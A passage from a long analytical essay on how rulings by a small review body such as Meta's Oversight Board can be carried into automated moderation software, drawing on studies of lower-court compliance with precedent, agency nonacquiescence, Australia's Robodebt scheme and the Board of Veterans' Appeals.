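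In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) built to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to apply several policies to each text. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every policy right for about 46 per cent of the texts, compared with about 43 per cent for GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship.

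That sounds worse than it is, because the scoring is strict. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably better. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still beat the policy-reading models, so an operator with plenty of examples may do better by retraining. Changing the policy text suits a new ruling, because the ruling comes with only one example.

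Changing the text can also have side effects, and the two counts from the statue example apply here. Engineers can run the old and new prompts on the same posts in an afternoon, which is much less work than making the comparison for a retrained classifier. The edit lasts until someone rewrites the policy or replaces the model, since a new model may interpret the same sentence differently.

### Past rulings as examples

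The operator can also give the model the rulings themselves. When a post arrives, software searches a library of past cases for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt with their outcomes. The model then uses them to decide the new case, much as a judge uses precedent.

Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this idea in *Case Law Grounding*, with five groups and two kinds of decision task. They compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines, and measured how often each matched the answers they treated as correct. Decisions based on past cases were significantly more accurate in four of the five groups. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the decisions, and 21 to 33 points when language models did. Retrieving more cases helped, and so did requiring the decision to follow the precedents selected as relevant.

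This is encouraging for a small review body because it suggests that a model can use examples without retraining. But the experiment tested how well a group's past decisions guide new decisions by the same group. Meta's system would have to follow the judgement of outsiders, using just over 200 published Oversight Board decisions. The Board chose those cases partly because they were unusual, and a model that sees only hard cases may learn little about ordinary ones.

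Retrieval can fail before the model decides anything. A search based on appearance might return the statue ruling for every picture of a pale body but miss it for a bronze figure photographed at night. The library also needs rules about what to include. The Board's summary decisions have no precedential value, so a library limited to precedents would leave out its 15 breast cancer rulings from 2025, even though they may be the Board's most useful examples on that subject.

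One advantage of a library of rulings is that it is separate from the model, so the operator can replace the model and keep the cases. Engineers then only have to test whether the new model applies them in the same way.

### Meta's move to language models

The last two routes matter more now because Meta is handing much of its moderation to language models. In March 2026, Meta (2026) confirmed its plan to move enforcement to more advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would also cut back on the outside companies that supply human moderators.

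Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. The company expected AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta says that in its latest tests these systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10 per cent more violations. They could still do much worse than that average on some subjects or in some languages. Employees told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In October 2026 the Oversight Board received a public comment, CyberWell's *Respecting Human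 Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which lists the need to interpret context among the persistent problems.

Using language models for review complicates the fixes made after earlier rulings. Meta's breast cancer fix sent posts to human reviewers. If a language model now handles some of those reviews, the fix may pass a post from one automated system to another. The language model may well be better at recognising a medical image than the nudity classifier was, but the 2023 figures no longer show what happens to these posts.

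Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. Corrections made on appeal can therefore enter the system without a request from the Board. If the cartoon appeals were in the training data, they would include 210 decisions to allow the picture and five to uphold its removal. Those five would not be marked as mistakes unless Meta had relabelled them after the Board took the case.

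Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Policy text that engineers wrote and tested for Gemini needs testing again on Muse Spark. A ruling that depended on a carefully worded sentence could lose its effect after the switch, even if nobody edits the sentence.

### Software compared with a lower court

Lower courts adopt a precedent slowly and unevenly, as judges come across it in their own cases, but software can apply a change to every post at once. If the engineers have understood the ruling and the change works as intended, the operator can reach a level of consistency in a day that a court system may never reach.

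An automated system applies a misreading of a ruling as evenly as it applies a correct reading. If 100 judges with equal caseloads each have a 10 per cent chance of misreading a ruling, about ten will misread it and about a tenth of the parallel cases will come out wrong. If one model decides all the cases and has the same chance of misreading the ruling, there is a 90 per cent chance that nearly all of them come out right and a 10 per cent chance that nearly all come out wrong. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the review body faces much more uncertainty about the effect of each ruling.

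A mistake that an automated system repeats every time is at least easier to fix. Meta could stop the removals of the Colombian cartoon by deleting one entry, while ten judges who misread a precedent may need ten separate reversals. A repeated mistake is also easier to notice, as long as someone looks at the appeals together instead of one at a time.

Judges can apply a ruling to unforeseen facts better than a retrained classifier can, because they have the ruling's reasons and the classifier is trained only on labels. A judge who reads that statues are allowed because they are art can work out that a bronze statue is covered and that a living performer in grey paint may not be. A language model can also use the panel's reasons if the operator includes them in the prompt, so there is good reason to give it the opinion as well as the outcome.

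Courts also preserve rulings more reliably than automated systems do. A precedent stays in the law reports when a judge retires, and the next judge can look it up. A new software version keeps a ruling only if engineers carry over the data, setting or text that held it. To avoid losing it, they can store the 2,000 statue pictures with their correct outcomes and test every new version on them before release. If the current version gets 1,600 right and the next one gets 300, the engineers know that the ruling has been lost.

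The stored set also needs unrelated pictures, so that the engineers notice side effects, and they have to add new examples from time to time or the software may become fitted to those particular statues. None of this is difficult or especially expensive for a company that already tests its software. But a small review body cannot run the test itself, so it depends on the operator wanting to know the result.

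## Why lower courts follow rulings that are seldom enforced

An operator that knows how to put a ruling into its software can still decide not to. Lower-court judges face a similar choice when a precedent requires a result they don't want. Westerland, Segal and colleagues note in *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2010) that the Supreme Court hears and reverses well under 1 per cent of lower-court cases. A judge who ignores a precedent will therefore usually avoid reversal. Even so, lower courts follow precedents far more often than they defy them.

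Researchers have offered five main explanations, which predict different things. If judges fear reversal, they should obey most where review is most likely. If they obey because they think the job requires it, the chance of review should make little difference. Judges may agree with the Supreme Court, in which case they follow it only when they would have reached the same result on their own. Judges on a panel may follow precedent because a colleague would expose a departure from it, so panels with mixed views should obey more than panels of like-minded judges. Finally, busy judges may follow precedent to avoid thinking a question through again, which should matter most in routine cases.

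### Does fear of reversal explain it?

*Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* tested the first explanation on 450 search-and-seizure decisions by the courts of appeals, fifteen for each year from 1961 to 1990. The decisions came from a collection that Cameron, Segal and Songer had built before they published the auditing model. The test used the facts of each search to predict how the Supreme Court would have ruled, then compared the prediction with the lower court's decision. The two matched in 354 cases, or 79 per cent.

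Some of that agreement is coincidence. If two courts decided independently and each upheld 80 per cent of searches, they would still agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

A better test is whether judges obeyed more when review was more likely. The study estimated the chance of review from what judges could see before ruling, such as whether other circuits disagreed about the question. Lower courts matched the predicted ruling in 50 of the 52 cases where the chance was 10 per cent or less, but in only five of the nine where it was above 80 per cent. Across the whole sample, obedience fell slightly as the chance of review rose.

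Caseload growth supports the same conclusion. The courts of appeals decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990. Any one decision became much less likely to reach the Supreme Court, but obedience barely changed.

The result held after the study adjusted for how predictable the Supreme Court's ruling was. The adjustment was needed because the Court tends to take hard cases, in which lower-court judges may not know what the justices want. One finding does support fear of reversal as an explanation, since circuits that the Court had recently reversed more often than others were somewhat more obedient. The gap in obedience was about four percentage points between circuits at the 20th and 80th percentiles for recent reversals, and about 17 points between the two extremes.

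The justices choose cases as an auditor would, but appeals judges don't seem to behave like taxpayers who fear an audit. The threat of review may have been too weak to matter in most of these cases. Trial judges might take it more seriously, because the losing party can usually appeal their rulings as of right.

### Which Supreme Court do judges follow?

Westerland and colleagues randomly sampled 500 Supreme Court cases from the 1953 to 1990 terms. They used a citation service that labels how later opinions treat a precedent, and found more than 10,000 treatments by the courts of appeals up to 2000. About 50 per cent followed the precedent, 29 per cent departed from it and the rest were neutral. Most of the departures distinguished the precedent, which a court can do in good faith when the facts differ, so 29 per cent probably overstates defiance.

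They then compared the politics of the Court that set each precedent with those of the Court sitting when the lower court applied it. When the two Courts were politically close, a lower court had a 54 per cent chance of treating the precedent favourably and a 25 per cent chance of treating it unfavourably. When they were far apart, the chances were 41 and 37 per cent. Once the analysis allowed for this distance, the lower-court judges' own politics made no measurable difference.

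One of their examples is the Fourth Circuit's 1999 decision in *United States v. Dickerson*. The liberal Supreme Court of 1966 had ruled in *Miranda v. Arizona* that police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. By 1999 the Court was much more conservative, and the Fourth Circuit held that a federal statute had displaced that rule. But the next year the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit by seven votes to two and kept *Miranda*, which shows that judges who try to anticipate the present Court can guess wrong.

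If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a review body's old rulings lose force when its membership changes, even if nobody overrules them. The Oversight Board's members serve limited terms, and an operator that expects new members to decide a question differently has less reason to keep applying the old ruling.

Westerland and colleagues found that the strongest influence came from judges in the same circuit. If a circuit had never treated a precedent favourably, its next panel had a 43 per cent chance of doing so. After three favourable treatments the chance was 50 per cent, after ten it was 64 per cent, and after thirty it was over 91 per cent. Unfavourable treatments also accumulated, and after thirty of them the chance of another was 62 per cent.

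Part of this may reflect the precedents themselves, since one that suits a circuit's usual cases will keep getting favourable treatment even if no judge copies another. But if earlier judges do influence later ones, the first few applications of a ruling matter a great deal. A review body would therefore benefit from checking how an operator handles the first parallel cases, before a narrow reading becomes habitual.

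Masood and Bowie (2023), in *Hierarchical Interactions and Compliance in Comparative Courts*, found that in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, fellow appeal judges' earlier treatment of a precedent affected its use more than the top court's later treatment did. In the UK, their model predicts about ten citations a year for the precedents that appeal judges had treated best, and about one every four years for those they had treated worst.

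Comparing the three countries also gives a rough test of whether lower courts comply because they fear reversal. Masood and Bowie put the rate of review at 37 per cent in the UK, 13 per cent in Canada and about 1 per cent in the US. These appear, from their caseload figures, to be shares of the petitions the top courts received. The top courts reviewed about 1.2 per cent of all appeal court decisions in the UK, 1.4 per cent in Canada and 0.2 per cent in the US.

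| Country | Share of appeal decisions reviewed | Favourable share of non-neutral treatments |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 87% |
| Canada | 1.4% | 82% |
| United States | 0.2% | 76% |

American judges face the least review and treat precedents least favourably, as the deterrence theory predicts. But the gap in treatment is small given the sevenfold difference in review, and the countries differ in many other ways. British appeal judges rise through a legal career, while American appeal judges are chosen by presidents and senators partly for their politics. The citation services in the three countries may also apply their labels differently.

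### Where the findings conflict

Masood and Bowie found no significant effect of ideological distance between the lower-court panel and the Court that set the precedent in any of the three countries. This is consistent with Westerland and colleagues, who also found no effect from that distance but did find that the Supreme Court's own ideological movement mattered.

The conflicting findings on judges' own politics are harder to reconcile. In the search cases, a panel's politics strongly affected whether it ruled as the Supreme Court would have, but in the citation study, politics had no effect on how a panel treated precedents. Both results could be right if judges accept the rule but apply it to the facts in a way that suits them, as some trial judges seem to do in sentencing.

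Smith (2014) argues in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above* that lower-court judges have more freedom to follow their preferences when a case depends on its facts, because higher courts are less likely to review disputes about facts than disputes about law.

Salam (2022), in *Ideological Determinants of Citations to Supreme Court Precedent Across the Federal Judiciary*, counted citations to Supreme Court cases decided between 1969 and 2005. As the Court moved away from the views it held when it set a precedent, the courts of appeals cited the precedent less, but the trial courts cited it more. Trial judges answer first to their own court of appeals, so they may have less reason to watch the Supreme Court's politics. However, a citation doesn't prove obedience, because a judge can cite a case to explain why it doesn't apply.

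### A test with randomly assigned judges

All these studies compare cases that may differ in ways nobody measured. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, by Chen, Frankenreiter and Yeh, comes closer to isolating cause and effect by using the random assignment of judges to cases in federal courts of appeals.

They studied piercing the corporate veil, a doctrine of business law. A company's owners normally don't have to pay its debts, but under this doctrine a judge can make them pay if, for example, the company was a sham or never had enough money to operate. The test is vague, which leaves judges a lot of freedom, and judges with different backgrounds tend to apply it differently. An appeals court's decision therefore depends partly on which three judges are drawn for the case.

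Chen and colleagues studied trial-court cases that were already under way when the court of appeals above them issued such a ruling. A new precedent changes which disputes people bring to court, so if the study had included cases filed after the ruling, a change in results could have come from a change in the mix of cases.

Trial judges were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule for the plaintiff after the court of appeals ruled in favour of piercing. Rulings against piercing had no clear effect. Only rulings that concerned the same doctrine and decided the merits of the claim influenced trial judges. Whether the court of appeals had reversed the lower court's decision made no significant difference.

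This is unusually direct evidence of steering, because the random draw provides a comparison that a before-and-after count lacks. It also suggests that a small review body should care more about the rule it publishes than about the error it corrects, since explaining a mistake properly once would do more than reversing it in five more cases. A ruling that upholds a decision may guide other judges as effectively as one that overturns it. If so, the Oversight Board lost nothing by choosing an account ban it later upheld, as long as its principles were clear and Meta's staff had a reason to read them.

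Only 78 of the 425 trial-court cases ended in a judgment, and only 20 of those followed a ruling in favour of piercing. Plaintiffs won at least something in 17 of the 20. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reversals. It also recorded whether the plaintiff won anything, which is not quite the same as whether the judge pierced the veil. Half the cases lasted less than eight months, so the results don't show whether the effect of a ruling persists for years.

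Chen and colleagues conclude that judges want to follow the law and are not just pursuing their own policies. That is plausible, but the study's design can't distinguish a sense of duty from fear of reversal. Losing parties appeal in 10 to 20 per cent of trial-court cases, so trial judges face far more review than the courts of appeals do. A trial judge who cared only about avoiding reversal would also follow the newest ruling, because it shows what the higher court will reverse. The study found no effect of reversals, but this shows only that judges didn't respond more strongly when a precedent also reversed one of their colleagues.

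### Colleagues who could expose defiance

Courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. *Panel Composition and Judicial Compliance on the US Courts of Appeals* (Kastellec, 2007) added such a judge to the auditing model. A dissent points the higher court to the problem, which makes the case easier to review.

Suppose the higher court excludes evidence from searches that score above 1, and the panel's majority would prefer a cut-point of 0. In this version of the model, the higher court minds a wrong result more the further the search is from its own cut-point. If a review takes 0.5 units of effort, the majority can safely disobey on searches that score between 0.5 and 1. If a dissent reduces that effort by 60 per cent, to 0.2, the majority can safely disobey only between 0.8 and 1.

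The third judge will write the dissent only if the result matters enough to be worth the work. When the threat is believable, the majority obeys and the judge never has to write it. A low rate of dissent therefore doesn't prove that potential dissenters have no influence. (If judges dissented in every case, on the other hand, dissents would tell the higher court nothing about where to look.)

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the logic. Kastellec describes a study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., from 1991 to 1995. It examined how judges applied a Supreme Court doctrine, since overruled, that required them to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. When deferring went against the majority's politics, panels with a judge from the other party deferred 62 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent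 for panels of three judges from the same party.

Although this effect resembles whistleblowing, it appeared mostly on panels with a Republican majority. The Supreme Court was conservative too, so those judges had little reason to fear that a Democratic colleague would alert it. Cross and Tiller suggested that the lone judge may instead make the others notice that they are bending the rule. Kastellec replies that a conservative Court doesn't want the conservative result in every case, and that a proper test would have to consider the facts of each one. He wrote that, as of 2007, no study had systematically tied the influence of mixed panels to obedience.

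Cross and Tiller's explanation is more hopeful for a small review body, because a colleague who makes the others notice what they are doing has an effect even when there is almost no chance of outside review.

### Defiance or confusion?

Lower courts sometimes defy rulings openly. Some southern judges resisted desegregating schools after *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and in 2004 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accused the Fifth Circuit of giving lip service to the Supreme Court's death-penalty rulings. But a judge who seems to defy a ruling may not know what it requires.

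That problem became public in 2025, when the Trump administration filed a series of emergency applications asking the Supreme Court to suspend lower court orders while the cases continued. The Court decides such applications quickly, usually without oral argument and sometimes without giving reasons. Judges and justices disagreed about how far the Court's emergency rulings bind lower courts in later, similar cases.

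In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court let the government temporarily withhold certain education grants. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that the challengers had probably sued in the wrong court. In June, William Young, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the government had unlawfully cancelled medical research grants. In August, the Supreme Court suspended the part of his ruling that restored those grants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that lower-court judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. The next month, Young apologised in open court and said he had not understood that an emergency order was a precedent.

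Four of the nine justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, would have left Young's ruling fully in force. Because the justices split five to four on whether an earlier order settled the case, it is hard to call Young defiant for misjudging that question.

The Court had tried to explain the status of these orders in July 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle*. It said they do not settle the merits but should "inform" how lower courts use their discretion "in like cases". This leaves open which cases are alike. If the Court gives no reasons, a lower court has only the facts and the outcome to go on, as in the result model of precedent, and may not know which facts mattered.

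In May 2025, for example, the Court let the government end temporary legal protection for many Venezuelan migrants without explaining why. A trial judge in California later ruled against the government again, in a final judgment on a fuller record. The judge could reasonably have thought that this was a different situation, but in October the justices suspended that ruling too, saying that the arguments and harms were largely the same.

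In the veil-piercing cases, only rulings on the merits influenced trial judges, which is another reason to doubt that unexplained orders have much influence beyond the cases they decide. Quick orders may also lead friendly judges to pander, as Hirsch and colleagues predict for summary reversals.

Even when the Supreme Court explains a ruling in full, lower courts are still accused of defying it. In January 2026 Berger, a property rights lawyer, argued in *The point of judicial hierarchy* that lower courts were defying *Tyler v. Hennepin County*. The Supreme Court held unanimously in that 2023 case that a county could not sell a woman's home to collect a tax debt and keep the money left over. Berger has argued several such cases himself, so his is an advocate's view. The ruling settled the main question but left lower courts to work out, for instance, what counts as a fair procedure for claiming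 the surplus.

A small review body will be tempted to make up for its size by issuing many short rulings, which can leave people guessing which other cases they cover. The Oversight Board avoids this one part of the problem by giving its summary decisions no precedential value. If the Board wanted short rulings to cover parallel cases, each would need at least a sentence stating the rule.

### What could work on a company

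Most of this evidence is about people who trained as lawyers, explain their decisions in public and have secure jobs. A software operator could copy some of those conditions.

Of the reasons lower courts follow precedent, publicity is the easiest for a company to copy. Judges usually have to explain a departure from precedent in an opinion, but a company can leave its classifier unchanged after a ruling without writing anything. It could publish a short record for each ruling, giving the date of any software change and the number of parallel cases that came out differently, so that outsiders could see where the record was blank.

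Clear rules should also help, although the court studies don't prove it. Westerland and colleagues found that lower courts were no less willing to follow a precedent when it covered several legal issues or drew dissents. The number of issues and the presence of dissents are crude measures of clarity, and the disputes of 2025 are probably a better guide. Engineers need clarity more than judges do, because they have to decide what a ruling means before new cases arrive.

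Following precedent is often the quickest way for a judge to finish a case, but a company saves the most effort by doing nothing after a ruling, since its software will go on deciding cases as before. A review body can weaken this incentive to do nothing by making its rulings easier to use. With a ruling on nude statues, for example, it could supply a sentence for the written policy and fifty pictures labelled "allow" or "remove" for testing.

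A company also has potential dissenters, such as an engineer who knows that nobody made the fix. But she can't publish a dissent, and her employer can dismiss her, while a federal judge has a job for life. The operator would have to give particular employees the right to report to the review body, and protect those who do, for them to play the role of a dissenting judge. One honest report could save the review body months of investigation, much as a dissent in Kastellec's model spares a higher court from investigating.

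Professional duty is much harder to transfer. *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* suggests, explicitly as speculation, that judges mostly obey because they are trying to reach legally sound decisions. They learned in law school that a higher court's ruling is part of the law, and they write for other lawyers who believe the same. An engineer who ignores a review panel loses no standing among other engineers. A company could teach its staff to treat rulings as binding, but it would also control their bonuses and promotions, and it could drop the training whenever the rulings became expensive.

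Legal training alone isn't enough to make people follow precedent, either. Some American government agencies with many lawyers have obeyed a court ruling in the case it decided but not changed how they handled other cases.

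## Public agencies that were overruled case by case

Non-acquiescence is the legal term for an agency obeying a court ruling only in the case the court decided. The best-known example is the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits.

In 1980 Congress told the Social Security Administration to check more often whether people receiving disability benefits were still disabled. Between 1981 and 1984 the agency stopped payments to almost half a million of them. It made people prove their disability again, so many lost their benefits even though their health had not improved. Federal courts of appeals ruled that the law did not allow this. The agency paid the people who had sued but kept using its test for everyone else, even in the regions those courts covered.

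### For and against ignoring a precedent

Estreicher and Revesz (1989), in *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies*, distinguish two versions of nonacquiescence. In the first, an agency that loses in California keeps its policy in New York, where a different court of appeals has yet to rule. Few lawyers object to that, because the courts of appeals do not bind one another and the Supreme Court benefits from seeing how several of them answer the same question. In the second, which is disputed and which Social Security used, the agency keeps its policy in California too.

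Agencies that ignore a court's precedent argue that a national programme should treat people alike wherever they live, that Congress made them responsible for running the programme, and that the first court to rule against them may be wrong. Estreicher and Revesz partly accepted these arguments. They thought an agency could ignore a precedent inside the court's own region, but only temporarily, while it made reasonable attempts to change the courts' minds.

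Diller and Morawetz (1990), in *Intracircuit Nonacquiescence and the Breakdown of the Rule of Law*, rejected even that. They argued that the practice creates systematic inequality between claimants, and that the proposed standard encourages agencies to violate the separation of powers, due process and equal protection. Estreicher and Revesz (1990) replied in *The Uneasy Case Against Intracircuit Nonacquiescence* that their critics were treating agencies like trial courts, when agencies are the main policymakers for the laws they administer.

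Uniformity is a weaker reason for an agency to ignore a regional court than it seems, because ignoring the court also makes benefits uneven. Suppose 10,000 people in one region lose their benefits under a test that the regional court has rejected, and one in ten sues and wins. The agency pays those 1,000 and refuses 9,000 others with equally good claims, so neighbours are treated differently depending on who found a lawyer. Obeying the court would avoid this, although benefits would then differ between regions.

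In 1984 two US attorneys, who represent the federal government in court, announced that they would not defend cases in which an agency had violated the regional court's precedent. That year Congress passed a law generally requiring evidence of medical improvement before the agency could end someone's benefits. By then roughly 200,000 people had won their benefits back on appeal. Under regulations adopted in 1990, the agency publishes a notice when a court of appeals rules against its policy, and it applies the ruling across that court's region.

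### How Robodebt calculated debts

Social Security disagreed with the courts openly. In Australia, the Department of Human Services lost hundreds of cases about an automated debt scheme, and hardly anyone outside the government knew.

The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software looked for welfare overpayments. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the recipient had reported (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021). If the recipient could not explain the difference, the department declared a debt.

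A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports no income and correctly receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The software divides $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and calculates her benefit as if she had earned $1,000 in each. At that income she would have been entitled to only $150 a fortnight, so the software claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

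Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on welfare have casual or intermittent work. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it.

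Terry Carney, a law professor who had also sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while Robodebt produced 20,000 a week. He counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 433,000 people, probably because it counts a narrower set of debts. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from this group and collected about $751 million.

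### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. They first had to complete the department's internal review. Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

On 8 March 2017 he decided one of those cases himself. He held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt, and directed the department to recalculate using the person's fortnightly salary records. A department lawyer found no legal error in the decision and no grounds for an appeal. The department did not appeal, but the software continued to average other people's incomes.

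Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, and other members of the tribunal reached similar conclusions. The tribunal corrected hundreds of individual decisions without steering the system. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal rejected debts because of averaging in 431 cases and accepted the method in 114. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, gave the first figure as 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

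The department could keep the scheme going partly because the tribunal's first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have led to a public ruling. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the reasoning from everyone else with the same kind of debt. In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped one appeal after receiving internal advice that it would make the question of legality public and undermine the scheme's "whole approach".

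The department also did not tell tribunal members about the rulings against it. It then justified rejecting those rulings by saying that not all members agreed with them. The 114 favourable decisions gave this argument some support, but the members who made them had not considered the legal provisions Carney relied on. Some of those members might have decided differently if the department had shown them his reasoning, so its silence may have helped create the disagreement.

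This was only partly strategy, because the department also had no system for drawing general lessons from tribunal decisions. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Losing also cost the government little. It was claiming $1.763 billion from 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each. If the 431 people who won at the tribunal each owed that much, cancelling their debts cost around $1.75 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the total. A department that wanted the savings had no financial reason to apply the tribunal's decisions to other people's debts.

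### What stopped it

In 2018 another tribunal decision and an article by Carney prompted the Department of Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's lawyers wrote in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised and did not act on it. The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, planned to discuss the legality of the scheme in a 2019 report, but removed that section after the head of Human Services told him the legal position was "not uncertain".

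The effective pressure came from two Federal Court lawsuits. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, and Deanna Amato challenged hers in June. A Federal Court judgment would be public and carry far more weight than a tribunal decision. In both cases, the government tried to prevent a ruling on averaging.

Masterton's case forced the department to get proper legal advice. In March the government's solicitors wrote in a draft that she had good prospects of winning and recommended consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer. The department took five months to send him the papers. His opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed that averaging alone could not support a debt. The minister learned of it on 29 October and on 8 November told the department to stop.

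On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The court made its order in Amato's favour eight days later, so the government had already changed the system in anticipation of a judgment.

Officials could stop the averaging within days of deciding to, so technical difficulty had not been the obstacle. The earlier rulings may have helped a little by prompting the 2018 advice, but they did not stop the scheme.

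A class action began on the day of the announcement and led to a settlement of about $112 million in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. By then the debts had long ceased to exist, and many of the ministers and officials responsible had left their posts.

### Making the department learn from its defeats

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, recommended that officials identify tribunal cases with significant legal or policy implications and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decision-making. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the inquiry's proposals in full or in principle, according to its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It rejected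 a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Carney says this secrecy could still hide the workings of a future scheme.

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024. Its president can send important cases to a special appeals panel, and other members, apart from judges, must "have regard" to that panel's rulings. The tribunal can also report a systemic problem to the department responsible, which then has three months to say what it has done. This is close to a duty to generalise, although Carney points out that the department may miss the deadline, or reply on time without fixing the problem.

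An early test went fairly well. In 2024 a senior panel of the outgoing tribunal found that the department seemed to have allocated a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department was reasonably quick to pause recovery of other debts with the same problem. The British government, by contrast, made no general change after similar rulings about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, saying that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Visible rulings don't remove an operator's reasons for resisting, and an expensive fix is harder to win than one that takes a single instruction.

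### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Robodebt rulings came after the department had made its decision. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, tried to catch errors earlier. For nearly fifteen years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

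A computer picked the drafts for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts can be compared fairly, as judges could be in the veil-piercing study because they were randomly assigned.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this design on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Reviewed decisions were about as likely as the others to be appealed, and about as likely to be reversed or sent back. With tens of thousands of cases in the reviewed group, the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit from the programme.

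Ho and colleagues blame the programme's other purpose, producing an accuracy rate for the agency to report. Each error the reviewers flagged lowered that rate, so an agency that wanted a good score had a reason to flag few. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the board claimed to be 94 per cent accurate in 2018, when it decided 85,288 cases, up from 52,661 the year before. David Ames, a co-author of the study, called the accuracy figure "essentially arbitrary" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019) and said the talented lawyers who produced it could have been reducing errors instead.

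Every judge knew that any draft might be reviewed. If this made judges more careful with all their drafts, both groups would have improved equally and the study would have found no difference between them. The result is therefore strong evidence that review did not improve the reviewed cases, but weaker evidence about whether it deterred errors or taught judges across the whole board. Still, judges are unlikely to have learned much from the review memos, since the memos did so little to improve the cases they discussed.

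Improving other cases would require finding out why judges kept making the same mistakes. According to a later review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month and had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. The random sample was a good way to measure mistakes, but the board had no equally good way to act on them.

### The patent office's Fintiv decision

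Two chosen cases set the rule for the whole Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal at the US Patent and Trademark Office. A company accused of infringing a patent can ask the board to cancel the patent. A panel of administrative judges first decides whether to accept the petition. It can refuse on the merits, because the petition is weak, or use its discretion to refuse for another reason.

One such reason is that a court will soon try a dispute over the same patent. In September 2018, a panel refused a petition partly on this ground in the *NHK* case. In March 2020, in *Apple v. Fintiv*, another panel listed six factors for judges to weigh, including how soon the trial is, how much work the court and the parties have done, how far the issues overlap, and how strong the petition is.

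An ordinary panel decision does not bind other panels, but if the office designates a decision as precedential, all panels must follow it. The office designated *NHK* on 7 May 2019 and *Fintiv* on 5 May 2020, according to the *Order Denying Plaintiffs Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from a lawsuit over the policy. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases said in *In re Motorola Solutions, Inc* (2025) that the office's director had set the agency's standard by designating these two decisions.

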